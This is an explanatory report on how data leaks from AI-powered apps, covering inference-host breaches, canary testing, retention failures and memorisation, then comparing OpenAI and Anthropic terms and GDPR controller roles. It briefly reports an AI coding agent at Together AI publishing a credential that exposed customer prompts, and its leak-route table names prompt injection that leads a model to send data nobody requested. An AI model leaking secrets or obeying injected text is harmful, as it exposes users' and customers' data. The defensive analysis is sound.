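An automatic scanner can't explain everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored list of links would also have been enough, but either way somebody had kept data from the prompt for more than three weeks.

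The absence of an alarm proves much less. Someone who steals prompts for their contents and never uses the keys won't trigger one, so more hosts may have been breached than the three detected. The letting agency's data could be valuable to a thief with no interest in AWS accounts.

### What the hosts admitted

Dragos didn't name the three breached hosts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company responded to Dragos's findings by removing three hosts and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's connection for a particular model. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of proven violations. It also notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

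As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the hosts it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Cornelißen adds that neither company has said whether the removed hosts are the three that Dragos found breached. Several hosts have published their own accounts, but they are not necessarily the ones OpenRouter removed.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes how an outsider downloaded samples of prompts that customers sent in June and July. Together had saved the samples in a private store for testing, and an AI coding agent working on its public code then published a credential that opened the store. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Together has since made zero data retention the default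 for new accounts, which would help against this kind of theft because there would be no saved samples to download.

It would not have helped at Phala, where an attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections and could read requests as the server processed them. Phala's account covers requests made to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. Novita reported a different fault, a routing error that sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own API, where outsiders may have read or stored them. A builder may choose an independent host to keep prompts from the model's developer, but an error like Novita's sends them to that developer even without an attacker.

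NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who took control of a server through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, even those sent in NEAR AI's confidential mode. The intruder also obtained the account details of about 100 users and chat histories from 18 AI agents on an older system. A builder that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids relying on an outside host, but if it uses SGLang, it has to find and install the security fixes itself.

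In November 2026, a breach at the host Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app, according to Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026). As with 302.ai, the people affected may never have heard of the host.

The software firm couldn't have detected a break-in that the host had missed, but it could have chosen more carefully where its requests went. OpenRouter lets builders restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints or exclude hosts that may store data. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* notes that opting out of training in the account settings doesn't exclude hosts that store prompts without training on them. Dragos also advises builders to choose the host themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Builders can also plant their own canaries and treat any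 use of one as a security incident.

### Memorised data and shared chats

A model can also leak information that nobody typed into the app. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts text well, and if a name and phone number appear often enough in the training data, the model may reproduce them exactly. The builder can't delete them from the weights, but the model provider can clean the training data and filter the model's output. Whether the weights count as personal data is a legal question that affects the companies' roles.

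Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public training datasets, including one that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. The scan shows what a model trained on these datasets could have memorised, but not what any model did memorise. Anyone who downloads the datasets can also find the credentials without using a model.

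Memorisation is hard to prove. If the drafting app put a tenant's correct phone number in a letter, the number might have come from the rent ledger, a web search or an earlier message, or the model might have invented a plausible number that happened to be right. An investigator should first rule out everything the app could read, then look for the number in material published before the model's training ended. A model can't have memorised information it first received after training, such as arrears the employee pasted in yesterday.

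Shared chats are a simpler case. A chat service can turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open, and a search engine may then list it. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results after users had created such links and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable. The users had made the pages public, but OpenAI had designed the box, which some people evidently didn't understand, and it later withdrew the option. The host platform can tell search engines not to list shared pages and can make the links expire, but the builder of a hosted assistant can't do either.

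### Narrowing down the route

The leaked material usually rules out some of these routes. If it contains complete conversations from one app over many months, the builder's database is the most likely source. A batch of prompts from unrelated apps, all sent to the same model within a few weeks, points to a host or router. If only a knowledge file has leaked, the investigator should check the host platform's download controls and the model's replies to users.

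| Leak route | Who could prevent it | Who could detect it | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open database or storage bucket | App builder, or the supplier that controls the storage | Its owner; outsiders who scan for open storage | Saved access rules and access logs |
| Trackers on the app's pages | App builder | Anyone who records browser traffic, except for transfers between servers | Test conversation with a made-up name |
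| Model repeats instructions or file passages | App builder, by leaving secrets out; model provider can only make it harder | App builder, through testing; whoever keeps the chat history | Chat record that matches the original text |
| Platform exposes a knowledge file | Host platform; app builder can switch off some tools | Host platform; outside testers | Messages sent to the browser and download logs |
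| Prompt injection in outside text | App builder, by limiting access; host platform, by controlling what the model can send | Whoever logs the connectors | Planted text followed by a transfer nobody requested |
| Break-in at a hosting company | Hosting company | Hosting company; anyone who planted a canary there | Server logs, or use of a secret sent only to that host |
| Hidden forwarding or logging by a reseller | Router or reseller; app builder, by choosing the host | Router, by tracing routes; anyone who planted a canary | Forwarding records, and canaries sent by different routes |
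| Ignored retention setting | Company that received the prompt | That company; anyone who planted a canary | Stored copies, or visits to a unique link long after the request |
| Memorised training data | Model provider | Model provider; outside testers | Match with training material that the app could not otherwise read |
| Shared chat listed by a search engine | Host platform; the user who shared it | Anyone who searches for it | Public link and the sharing settings at the time |

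## Reading the contracts and platform terms

Once investigators know which company leaked the data, they need the contract that covered how that company handled it. If the rent arrears data leaked from the software firm's database, the letting agency should start with its contract with the firm. If it leaked from OpenAI's logs, the most useful contract is the one between OpenAI and the firm, which the agency has probably never seen.

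### Finding the right version

Providers change their terms often, so the version online today may not be the one that applied on the day of the leak. OpenAI replaced its Business Terms with a Services Agreement on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on its developer forum. The agreement's current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a separate document with rules for particular products, changed in June and September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, and again on 13 November.

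Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show no date, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives their effective date as 17 June 2025. Changes to the terms normally take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them and don't apply retroactively. A builder should save a dated copy of each version, because one may be hard to find later.

Responsibility for a leak can depend on which version of the terms applied at the time. EU and UK law require a contract between a controller and its processor, which AI companies usually call a data processing addendum. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* required a builder who handled personal data to request the addendum by filling in a form, while the newer Services Agreement includes it automatically. A builder who had a leak under the older terms and never filled in the form may have had no such contract.

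The terms also depend on the type of account. If the agency's employee pasted the arrears into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI's contract would be with the employee, under its *Europe Terms of Use*. Anthropic also has separate terms for individuals and businesses.

Which companies a builder contracts with depends on its location and the platform it uses. A UK software firm gets its data processing addendum from OpenAI OpCo, a US company, while a French firm gets it from OpenAI Ireland. Anthropic's Irish company contracts with both firms, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides its disputes with them under Irish law. A builder who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI also has a contract with Amazon or Google. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for those platforms in its *Service Specific Terms*.

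### Comparing the API terms

The table compares the standard terms for the two companies' APIs. The OpenAI terms come from the Services Agreement of May 2025 and the addendum that took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the current agreement still has the 12-month cap, the intellectual property indemnity and the 30-day deletion rule. After a leak in 2026, a builder should check the exceptions in the current version, since their wording may have changed.

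| Clause | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection role | Processor, or sub-processor if the builder is itself a processor | Processor, with the builder as controller |
| Training on customers' content | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only if the customer opts in |
| Deletion after the contract ends | Within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive content | Within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and harmful use |
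| Security | Reasonable and appropriate measures | The same, with a list of specific measures |
| Notice of a personal data breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |
| Provider indemnifies builder against | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Builder indemnifies provider against | Claims related to the builder's app, its content or misuse of the service | Claims related to the builder's inputs or misuse of the service |
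| Liability cap | Amount the builder paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the builder's fees | Indemnities |

If the software firm is the letting agency's processor, OpenAI is a sub-processor, which is a company that a processor brings in to handle the same data. OpenAI (2025) allows for this chain in its addendum. In the main clause of Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the customer is the controller, which doesn't fit the software firm, but the addendum also includes standard clauses for transfers between two processors.

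Neither Anthropic nor Google trains on the firm's prompts by default, but the firm can agree to let them. Anthropic's opt-in is called Development Partner Mode, and Google's is a log-sharing option that lets reviewers read prompts. The agency can stop the firm from opting in only if their contract forbids it.

The 30 days in the table begin when the contract ends. They are separate from the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps abuse logs while the contract is running. OpenAI's addendum sets no fixed period for those logs and makes the builder responsible for choosing retention and deletion settings that comply with the law. If the software firm chose a service that stores every response, and a thief stole the stored letters from OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the firm should have chosen differently, but OpenAI would still be responsible for its own security.

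For Covered Models, Anthropic's Service Specific Terms override any earlier promise of zero retention. After a leak, a builder may therefore find that a signed zero-retention agreement didn't apply to the model the app was using. Even an agreement that did apply doesn't prove that the company followed it. In the Dragos tests, some hosts appear to have ignored such promises.

### Security promises and breach notice

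Anthropic's list of security measures could be useful evidence for a builder. It includes multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password) for every system that processes customers' data, encryption of stored data, and logs of what employees access. If an intruder got in through a system protected only by a password, the builder could point to a specific broken promise. OpenAI promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures, so the builder would first have to show what was reasonable. But Anthropic's customers also agree that the listed measures provide an appropriate level of security, so a builder would struggle to argue that Anthropic should have done more.

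Both addenda are written for builders who don't normally send sensitive data. Anthropic's lists "None" under special categories of personal data, which include health information and religious beliefs. OpenAI's says that no transfer of sensitive data is intended, but that users may include some unexpectedly. The maker of a therapy chatbot would struggle to call health information from its users unexpected. It should settle this with the provider before launch, because the provider could cite this wording after a leak.

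The two companies also define a breach differently. OpenAI's definition covers data held by its sub-processors and others acting for it. Anthropic's refers to "a breach of Anthropic's security", which may not include a break-in at one of its suppliers. Anthropic does accept liability for its suppliers' failures, within the contract's limits.

Both companies' notice clauses apply only to personal data, so neither covers the landlord's discounted fee. Anthropic treats everything the customer submits as confidential and promises to protect it with at least reasonable care. But neither its confidentiality clause nor the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the company to tell the customer about a leak. If a thief took only a file of landlords' fees, the software firm might have no contractual right to be told.

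After a breach, the firm may want to inspect the provider's systems. OpenAI allows one audit a year at the customer's expense. Where the law permits, it may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead. Anthropic allows a second audit within 12 months if there are signs that it has broken the addendum. When an audit responds to a breach, Anthropic doesn't charge for its own costs, but the firm would still have to pay its auditor.

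### Indemnities and caps

The indemnities from OpenAI and Anthropic help an app builder when, for example, a publisher claims that the model's output copies a book. They don't cover claims from tenants whose rent arrears the app leaked.

The builder's indemnity is broader. The May 2025 version requires the builder to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to the builder's app or content. Suppose strangers download tenants' arrears records from the software firm's open database, and some of the tenants sue OpenAI because its model wrote the letters. The firm would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, and the liability cap wouldn't apply.

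The outcome is less clear if the leak came from OpenAI's own systems. The tenants' claim would still be related to the firm's content, and the clause has no exception for OpenAI's own fault, although an arbitrator might read one into it. Under Anthropic's terms, by contrast, the builder owes no indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

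The cap applies to claims between the builder and the provider. A firm that pays OpenAI £200 a month could normally recover no more than £2,400 after a leak at OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement usually rules out claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. It allows them if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality promises, but the £2,400 limit still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Even if the firm proved that it lost a £30,000 client because of OpenAI's poor security, it could still recover only £2,400 without proof of such conduct.

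Anthropic's terms exclude liability for indirect losses, even after a security failure, and their liability cap has no exception for gross negligence. Both companies' limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court or arbitrator may refuse to enforce part of them.

Builders have even less protection when they use beta features, which providers release for testing. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta features and warns that they haven't been through the same security measures and audits as its standard services. Anthropic limits its liability for beta features to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. Investigators should check whether the leaked data passed through a beta feature, even if the rest of the app used standard services.

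### Apps inside ChatGPT

Developers whose apps run inside ChatGPT get much worse terms. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), last updated on 17 December 2025, cover apps, connectors and the actions in GPTs. The developer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the app, and OpenAI gives no indemnity in return. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 but sets no cap on the developer's. If the software firm offered its drafting tool both on its own website and inside ChatGPT, it would need to know which version leaked to tell which cap applied.

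The privacy terms also differ from those for the API. OpenAI and the developer agree that neither handles personal data on the other's behalf, so the developer doesn't get the promises OpenAI makes as a processor. The developer must promptly tell OpenAI about any breach involving its server or the requests it receives. OpenAI promises reasonable security for its own services, but these terms don't require it to tell the developer about a breach.

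OpenAI promises more when it hosts a site built with ChatGPT. Its *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* includes breach notice and help with the builder's legal duties. But the *ChatGPT Sites Terms* still make the builder responsible for how the site works, including its login features. The builder would therefore be responsible for a portal like Bondu's, which let in anyone with a Gmail account, even if OpenAI hosted it.

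The Service Terms make the builder of a GPT solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for what it uploads and for any output based on that material. They also contain a licence, which builders could easily miss, that lets the GPT's users copy and distribute material from the builder's files if it appears in an answer. A builder who put a confidential price list in a public GPT would therefore struggle to claim that a user misused prices the GPT had revealed. The licence covers the GPT's output, so it may not cover files that users downloaded through the Code Interpreter fault.

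Users of ChatGPT apps also accept risks. A user who enables an app instructs OpenAI to send it relevant parts of the conversation, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data once another company's app receives it. In its Service Terms, OpenAI warns that it neither develops nor verifies third-party apps and tells users to read each app's terms and privacy policy first. Users who read them could still miss an unsecured database, because no privacy policy would mention it.

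### Rules for getting into the directory

When OpenAI began listing apps in a public directory, it set conditions for developers. An app's privacy policy must cover what personal data the app collects, why, who receives it, how long the developer keeps it and what control users have. Apps may not collect passwords, API keys, government identity numbers, payment card details or protected health information. They may collect other sensitive data only if the app can't work without it, the user has given valid consent and the app prominently discloses the collection.

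Developers must verify their identity and, if their app requires a login, give OpenAI a demo account. An automated review checks the description of each tool's actions, such as whether it can delete something or send data to an outside destination. Developers can appeal any adverse finding. OpenAI also scans the written instructions that some plugins contain. It can remove an approved app for any reason, and the developer can appeal that too.

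These checks cover who the developer is, what the app asks for and how it behaves in a test. They would not normally show OpenAI who can open the developer's database or how long the developer keeps conversations. Removing the app would stop ChatGPT from sending it more data, but the developer would still have what it had already received.

Under the Service Terms, however, OpenAI has no obligation to review apps. It can therefore advertise a directory with entry rules without promising users that it has enforced those rules for any particular app.

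### Testing whether OpenAI enforced its rules

OpenAI already prohibited GPT actions from collecting passwords when Wu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis gathered their sample of 119,274 GPTs in May 2024. They found that 9.1% of GPTs embedded actions that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials. This is probably a percentage of the GPTs that had actions, because 9.1% of the whole sample would be about 10,850 GPTs, more than twice the number of distinct actions (4,592). But the same action can appear in many GPTs, so this isn't certain.

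The researchers gathered links from 13 sources, most of them independent websites that list GPTs, and downloaded each GPT's public description from OpenAI. Every action comes with a written specification of the data the model should send, such as "Email address of the user". The sample contained 40,261 of these data descriptions, in several languages and with many wordings for the same thing.

To sort the descriptions by data type, three people labelled 1,000 chosen at random and resolved their disagreements together. They started from Android's list of data types for phone apps and added new types where needed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the rest, using the labelled descriptions as examples. The final list had 145 data types. A fifth of the actions collected at least ten data items.

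The team also used a language model to compare these requests with the actions' privacy policies. The model extracted the sentences about data collection, then checked each type of data against them. One policy stated that the company collected only names and mailing addresses, but its action asked for an email address. Another stated that the company collected no personal information, but its action asked for the user's fitness level.

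Only 5.8% of the actions clearly disclosed their data collection, but that is a demanding standard, and nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of what they collected. Many of the other developers may have been careless rather than deceptive, especially if they copied a general company policy that never mentioned the action. Either way, users can't learn from the policy where their data goes.

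The requests for credentials are stronger evidence of weak enforcement. A request for a password was visible in the action's specification, so OpenAI could have searched for it without running the action or reading a privacy policy. Some developers may have needed a token to connect users to an account and designed the login badly, but OpenAI's rule prohibited that too.

The study is weaker evidence about the official GPT Store, because the researchers collected only 151 GPTs from it and found most of the others through independent lists. Some of those others may never have gone through whatever review the store required, but OpenAI still hosted them and let the public use them.

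Wei and colleagues, who extracted the instructions from thousands of GPTs, also found that 738 of the 1,568 GPTs that used outside services collected the queries users sent. Collecting queries doesn't by itself break a rule, because a travel service needs to know where the user wants to go. But users can put anything in a query, including a tenant's name. The researchers identified only eight GPTs that asked for personal data they clearly didn't need, such as an email address.

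OpenAI has tightened its process since then. TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025) reports that OpenAI began accepting submissions for ChatGPT apps in December 2025, requiring a privacy policy and telling users what types of data an app may receive. The current rules add identity checks and automated review of each tool. They also forbid developers from hiding operations behind one general-purpose tool, a practice that would make the specification useless to a reviewer.

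The 2024 figures therefore describe an older system, which OpenAI is now retiring. The new rules look better, but apps may not follow them, since some collected passwords despite a ban. Someone could repeat the Washington University test on the current directory by comparing what each tool requests with what its privacy policy discloses. OpenAI could run the same comparison before it lists an app and again whenever the app changes.

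### What a small builder can negotiate

A builder who pays a few hundred pounds a month probably can't persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to raise a liability cap. Anthropic's terms can be amended if both sides sign the changes, and large buyers do get amendments. For example, Carahsoft, which sells software to public bodies, publishes a version of Anthropic's terms amended for the US government. A small firm can ask for changes too, but it is safer to budget for the standard terms.

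The software firm has more control over which services it buys and how it sets them up. It can apply for zero data retention, avoid beta features and Covered Models, and choose a provider that promises to notify it of a breach within a fixed time. It can also object when a provider adds a supplier that will handle personal data. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object and may let them leave if it can't find an alternative. Anthropic gives them 15 days and promises to look for a solution.

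The firm can negotiate more easily with its own customers and contractors. It should avoid promising the letting agency more than it can deliver. If the firm guarantees to report every breach within 24 hours of it happening, but Anthropic can take 48 hours after discovering a breach to tell the firm, the firm could break its promise before it hears about the leak.

### What a contract can't change

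The tenant whose arrears leaked never agreed to a liability cap, an arbitration clause or a term that makes the builder "solely responsible". OpenAI can use that term to recover costs from the builder, but not to take away the tenant's legal rights against OpenAI. Similarly, the software firm cannot refuse a tenant's claim on the grounds that its contract with the agency puts all responsibility on the agency.

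A contract can, however, give rights to people who didn't sign it. Anthropic's addendum includes the European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad, which take priority over the rest of the contract. People whose data is transferred under these clauses can enforce many of the promises themselves. The tenant may therefore be able to rely on the addendum, even though neither the tenant nor the letting agency has seen it.

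The companies also can't set their data protection roles by contract alone. OpenAI and the developer agree in the App Developer Terms to be separate and independent controllers, but a regulator can still treat them as joint controllers if the facts support that.

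## Deciding who is controller, processor or joint controller

The three roles in data protection law carry different duties. A controller must have a legal reason to use personal data, tell people how it uses their data and report many breaches to the regulator. A processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and tell the controller about a breach. Joint controllers share a controller's duties, and each may have to compensate the people harmed.

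The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sets the test for these roles. The UK kept its own version after Brexit, with the same definitions of the roles.

### What makes a company a controller

Article 4(7) defines a controller as whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing", meaning why and how the data is processed. Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree openly on who does what. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means becomes a controller for that processing.

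Processing covers nearly everything a company can do with data, including collecting, storing, reading, sending and deleting it. The test applies to each of these operations separately.

According to the ICO, a processor can still choose the hardware, computing resources and cybersecurity arrangements, but a company that decides what types of personal data to collect or what to use the data for is a controller. Being paid to provide a service doesn't make a company a controller. *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?* (Duhs, 2026) cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, that a processor has no purpose of its own beyond its business interest in providing the service.

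In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) applied the test to an app that a company built for a public body. In March 2020 Lithuania's National Public Health Centre chose the company ITSS to make an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The centre's staff emailed ITSS about the questions the app should include. The two never signed a contract, and the centre dropped the purchase for lack of money. But the app had already been in Google's and Apple's stores for about seven weeks without the centre's authorisation, and 3,802 people had used it and entered details such as names, addresses and personal identification numbers.

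The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, while ITSS argued that it was the centre's processor.

The Court ruled that a body in the centre's position can be a controller if it influenced the processing for its own purposes and so took part in determining the purposes and means. The centre had commissioned the app to help manage the pandemic and had helped to shape the app's questions. It could be a controller even though it had never handled the data, signed a contract or bought the app. The app's privacy policy named the centre as a controller, but the Court would give that weight only if the centre had agreed to being named, expressly or implicitly.

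The centre could still avoid responsibility if it had expressly objected before the app's release. It asked ITSS to remove its name, but only on 15 May, nearly six weeks after the app had appeared. The Court left the Lithuanian court to check whether the centre had objected earlier.

The letting agency would be in a similar position if it had asked the software firm to build the drafting app and told it which tenant details to request. The agency could be a controller even if it never saw the database, and even if the app leaked during an unpaid trial. An agency that doesn't want the firm to launch the app should object in writing beforehand.

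Under the judgment, using people's data to test an app also counts as processing, unless the people are invented. If the firm copies real chats into a test database and the copy leaks, it can't dismiss the leak on the grounds that it came from a test system.

UK courts can take the 2023 judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the Brexit transition. The EU Court of Justice repeated its influence test in 2025 in *Russmedia*, a case about an online marketplace.

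### How the Court reached joint control

A company can be a joint controller of data it never sees. The CJEU made this clear in *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018) (*Wirtschaftsakademie*). The company there sold educational services and ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors through cookies and gave the company anonymous statistics about them.

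Nobody disputed that Facebook was a controller. According to the press release quoted in IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, Facebook primarily determined the purposes and means of the processing. But the company that ran the fan page also took part, because it set parameters, such as the page's target audience, that affected whose data Facebook used for the statistics. The Court held the two jointly responsible. A business that uses someone else's platform on standard terms can therefore become a controller, even if it did not help design the platform.

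A year later, the CJEU's judgment in *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019) limited how far this responsibility extends. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it or have a Facebook account. A summary of the case by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, explains that the shop had "decisive influence" over the transfer, because Facebook would have received nothing if the shop hadn't installed the button. Both companies also gained from the transfer, since the shop got publicity on Facebook and Facebook got data it could use commercially.

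The Court therefore treated them as joint controllers for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. It did not treat the shop as a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because the shop had no say in that. The shop had to tell visitors who it was and why it was collecting their data. If it relied on consent, it had to get that consent before sending the data. If the companies relied instead on a legitimate interest, a legal ground that doesn't need consent, each needed a legitimate interest of its own.

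Under the Lithuanian judgment, joint controllers can make one decision together or separate decisions that complement each other, as long as each decision has a tangible effect on the purposes and means. They don't all need access to the data. The GDPR requires them to make an agreement with each other, but they are joint controllers even if they don't.

Chatbot sites that let trackers collect conversations are in a similar position to Fashion ID. AI Lawyer, for example, sent users' email addresses and conversation titles or prompts to Meta and ByteDance. If those companies used the data for their own purposes, AI Lawyer was probably a joint controller for the transfer. It could argue that, unlike Fashion ID, it didn't know what the scripts on its site did. That defence seems weak, because AI Lawyer chose the scripts and could have tested them.

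*Wirtschaftsakademie* is a closer match for hosted assistants. Someone who makes a public GPT for tenants in arrears can't read the tenants' conversations with it, but decides what the GPT is for and may instruct it to ask about income and debts. A court could decide that the builder and OpenAI jointly control the collection of those answers. A builder who received no visitor statistics and wrote only general instructions would have a better argument against joint control than the company with the fan page had.

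### One app, operation by operation

The software firm collects and stores the letting agency's chats as the agency's processor. If the firm keeps old chats after the contract ends so it can study how customers use the product, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own.

Of a model provider's operations, training is the easiest to classify. Some companies told the ICO that a developer could improve its model with a customer's data and remain a processor, because the customer would benefit. The ICO rejected this argument in its December 2024 consultation report, *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. A developer that uses data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if its customers benefit too.

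In its worked examples, the ICO distinguishes this from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A developer that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, for that customer's use alone, may be a processor if the customer has real influence over the work. If the developer then wants to train its general model on what people type into the fine-tuned one, the customer has to agree to share that data with the developer as a separate controller.

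The software firm can't give that agreement on its own for tenants' data, because it is only the agency's processor. If it switches on Google's log sharing without asking the agency, it decides on a new use for the data. Article 28(10) would then probably make it a controller for sharing the logs, and the tenants could object both to the firm's decision and to whatever Google did with the logs.

Abuse logs are harder to classify. The ICO's examples don't mention them, but its rule about a company's own purposes seems to apply. OpenAI keeps these logs partly to catch customers who misuse its models, and a builder can't switch them off without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could reply that the logs are a security measure, which a processor may choose for itself, but that description suits logs that monitor the customer less well than logs that protect the customer's data from intruders.

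The role of a company that receives data through an action or connector depends on what it does with the data. If the drafting app fetches the rent ledger from accounting software that the agency already uses, the accounting company is probably another processor for the agency. Now suppose a consumer travel app sends users' questions to a hotel site, which uses them for its own marketing. By analogy with *Fashion ID*, the builder and the hotel site would be joint controllers for the transfer, and the hotel site would be the sole controller for the marketing.

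| Operation | Letting agency's drafting app | Similar app sold to consumers | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting chats | Agency is controller; software firm is processor | Software firm is controller | Firm adds trackers that collect data for other companies |
| Storing chats | Agency is controller; software firm is processor | Software firm is controller | Firm keeps the agency's chats for its own research |
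| Generating an answer | Agency is controller; model provider's role is disputed | Software firm is controller; model provider's role is disputed | How much influence the customer has over the processing |
| Keeping abuse logs | Model provider is probably controller | Model provider is probably controller | Provider keeps logs only to protect the customer's data |
| Training a general model on inputs | Model provider is controller | Model provider is controller | Provider only tunes a separate model on the customer's instructions |
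| Sending data through an action | Agency is controller; outside service is processor | Software firm and outside service may be joint controllers | Whether the outside service uses the data for itself |

These differences matter when data leaks from the model provider. OpenAI can argue that it was a processor for leaked responses that the software firm had chosen to store there. That will be harder to argue for leaked abuse logs, even though they may contain the same letter to the same tenant.

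### The dispute over models behind an API

The ICO calls models "closed-access" if they are at the more restricted end of a range, such as those that customers can use only through an API. The developer of such a model has already chosen the training data, the type of neural network, the training settings and the safety measures. Those choices partly determine how the model will handle a prompt from the letting agency, and neither the agency nor the software firm can change them. The ICO therefore expects joint control to be common when these models generate answers.

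A developer can be a processor if its customer has real influence over the purposes and means of the processing. The ICO thinks this may be possible in practice if the developer gives the customer enough information to check that the processing is lawful. Builders who lack that information should ask the developer for it or recognise that the developer controls part of the processing. A developer that only supplied a product for others to run may have no role in the processing.

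In *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank with corporate members, argues against treating joint control as the starting point. It points out that the builder chooses what to use the model for, tests whether it is suitable and decides whether to put personal data into it. The developer often doesn't know why a customer is processing someone's data. In CIPL's view, the developer is usually a controller when it trains the model and may be a processor when it handles prompts and answers, like any company that provides software as a service.

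CIPL also disputes that a developer becomes a controller by explaining too little about its model, though doing so may be a failure of transparency. In its view, a builder shouldn't be able to pass its duties to the developer by neglecting its own checks. Where both companies make decisions, CIPL often sees two controllers acting one after the other. The developer controls the training and the builder controls the later use, and neither shares the other's purpose.

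Other respondents raised practical objections. One trade body warned that the stronger company could use a joint arrangement to push duties onto the weaker one, and that people might wait longer for copies of their data. Cripps, a law firm, accepted most of the ICO's analysis in *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?* but worried about how developers, users of the model and the other companies in the chain would divide the work.

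The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers can agree on what each of them will do, but it changed its emphasis slightly. In August it had described joint control as likely for models of this kind, while in December it wrote that joint control is more likely where both companies "retain shared objectives or influence", which comes close to restating the legal definition. Many respondents had asked for more practical examples, but the ICO invited further discussion instead of providing them.

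The consultation drew only 16 responses. Five came from technology companies, four from industry groups, two from law firms and one from the creative industries. The ICO reports that 71% of survey respondents agreed with its initial analysis, but that was five out of seven, because the other nine responses arrived by email. These numbers are little help in deciding which view is right, but the responses do show what developers accept. Developers agree that they are controllers when they build their models, and some, including two generative AI developers, agree that they may sometimes be joint controllers when the models are later used.

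For an ordinary API call, the industry's argument looks stronger. The Court's test is whether a company influenced the processing for its own purposes. OpenAI's design choices affect how its model writes the letter to the tenant, but OpenAI has no interest in whether the tenant pays, and it would handle a prompt for a recipe in the same way. If it deleted the prompt immediately without using it for anything else, its only purpose would be to provide a paid service. As a joint controller, OpenAI would also need its own legal basis for using the tenant's data and would have to make sure the tenant learned of that use, although it has no relationship with the tenant.

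The ICO's argument is stronger when the provider does more than answer prompts. A builder can't properly instruct a company that won't explain what it keeps or that changes its retention rules for its own reasons. Some companies in the Dragos tests appear to have ignored a zero-retention flag. A company that does this and keeps the prompt for its own use has decided on a purpose for processing it, and would find it hard to claim afterwards that it was only a processor.

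### The promised UK code and the EU's approach

The ICO's views on this dispute are not binding, but its promised code of practice will carry more weight. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making. Once the code takes effect, probably not before 2027, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law.

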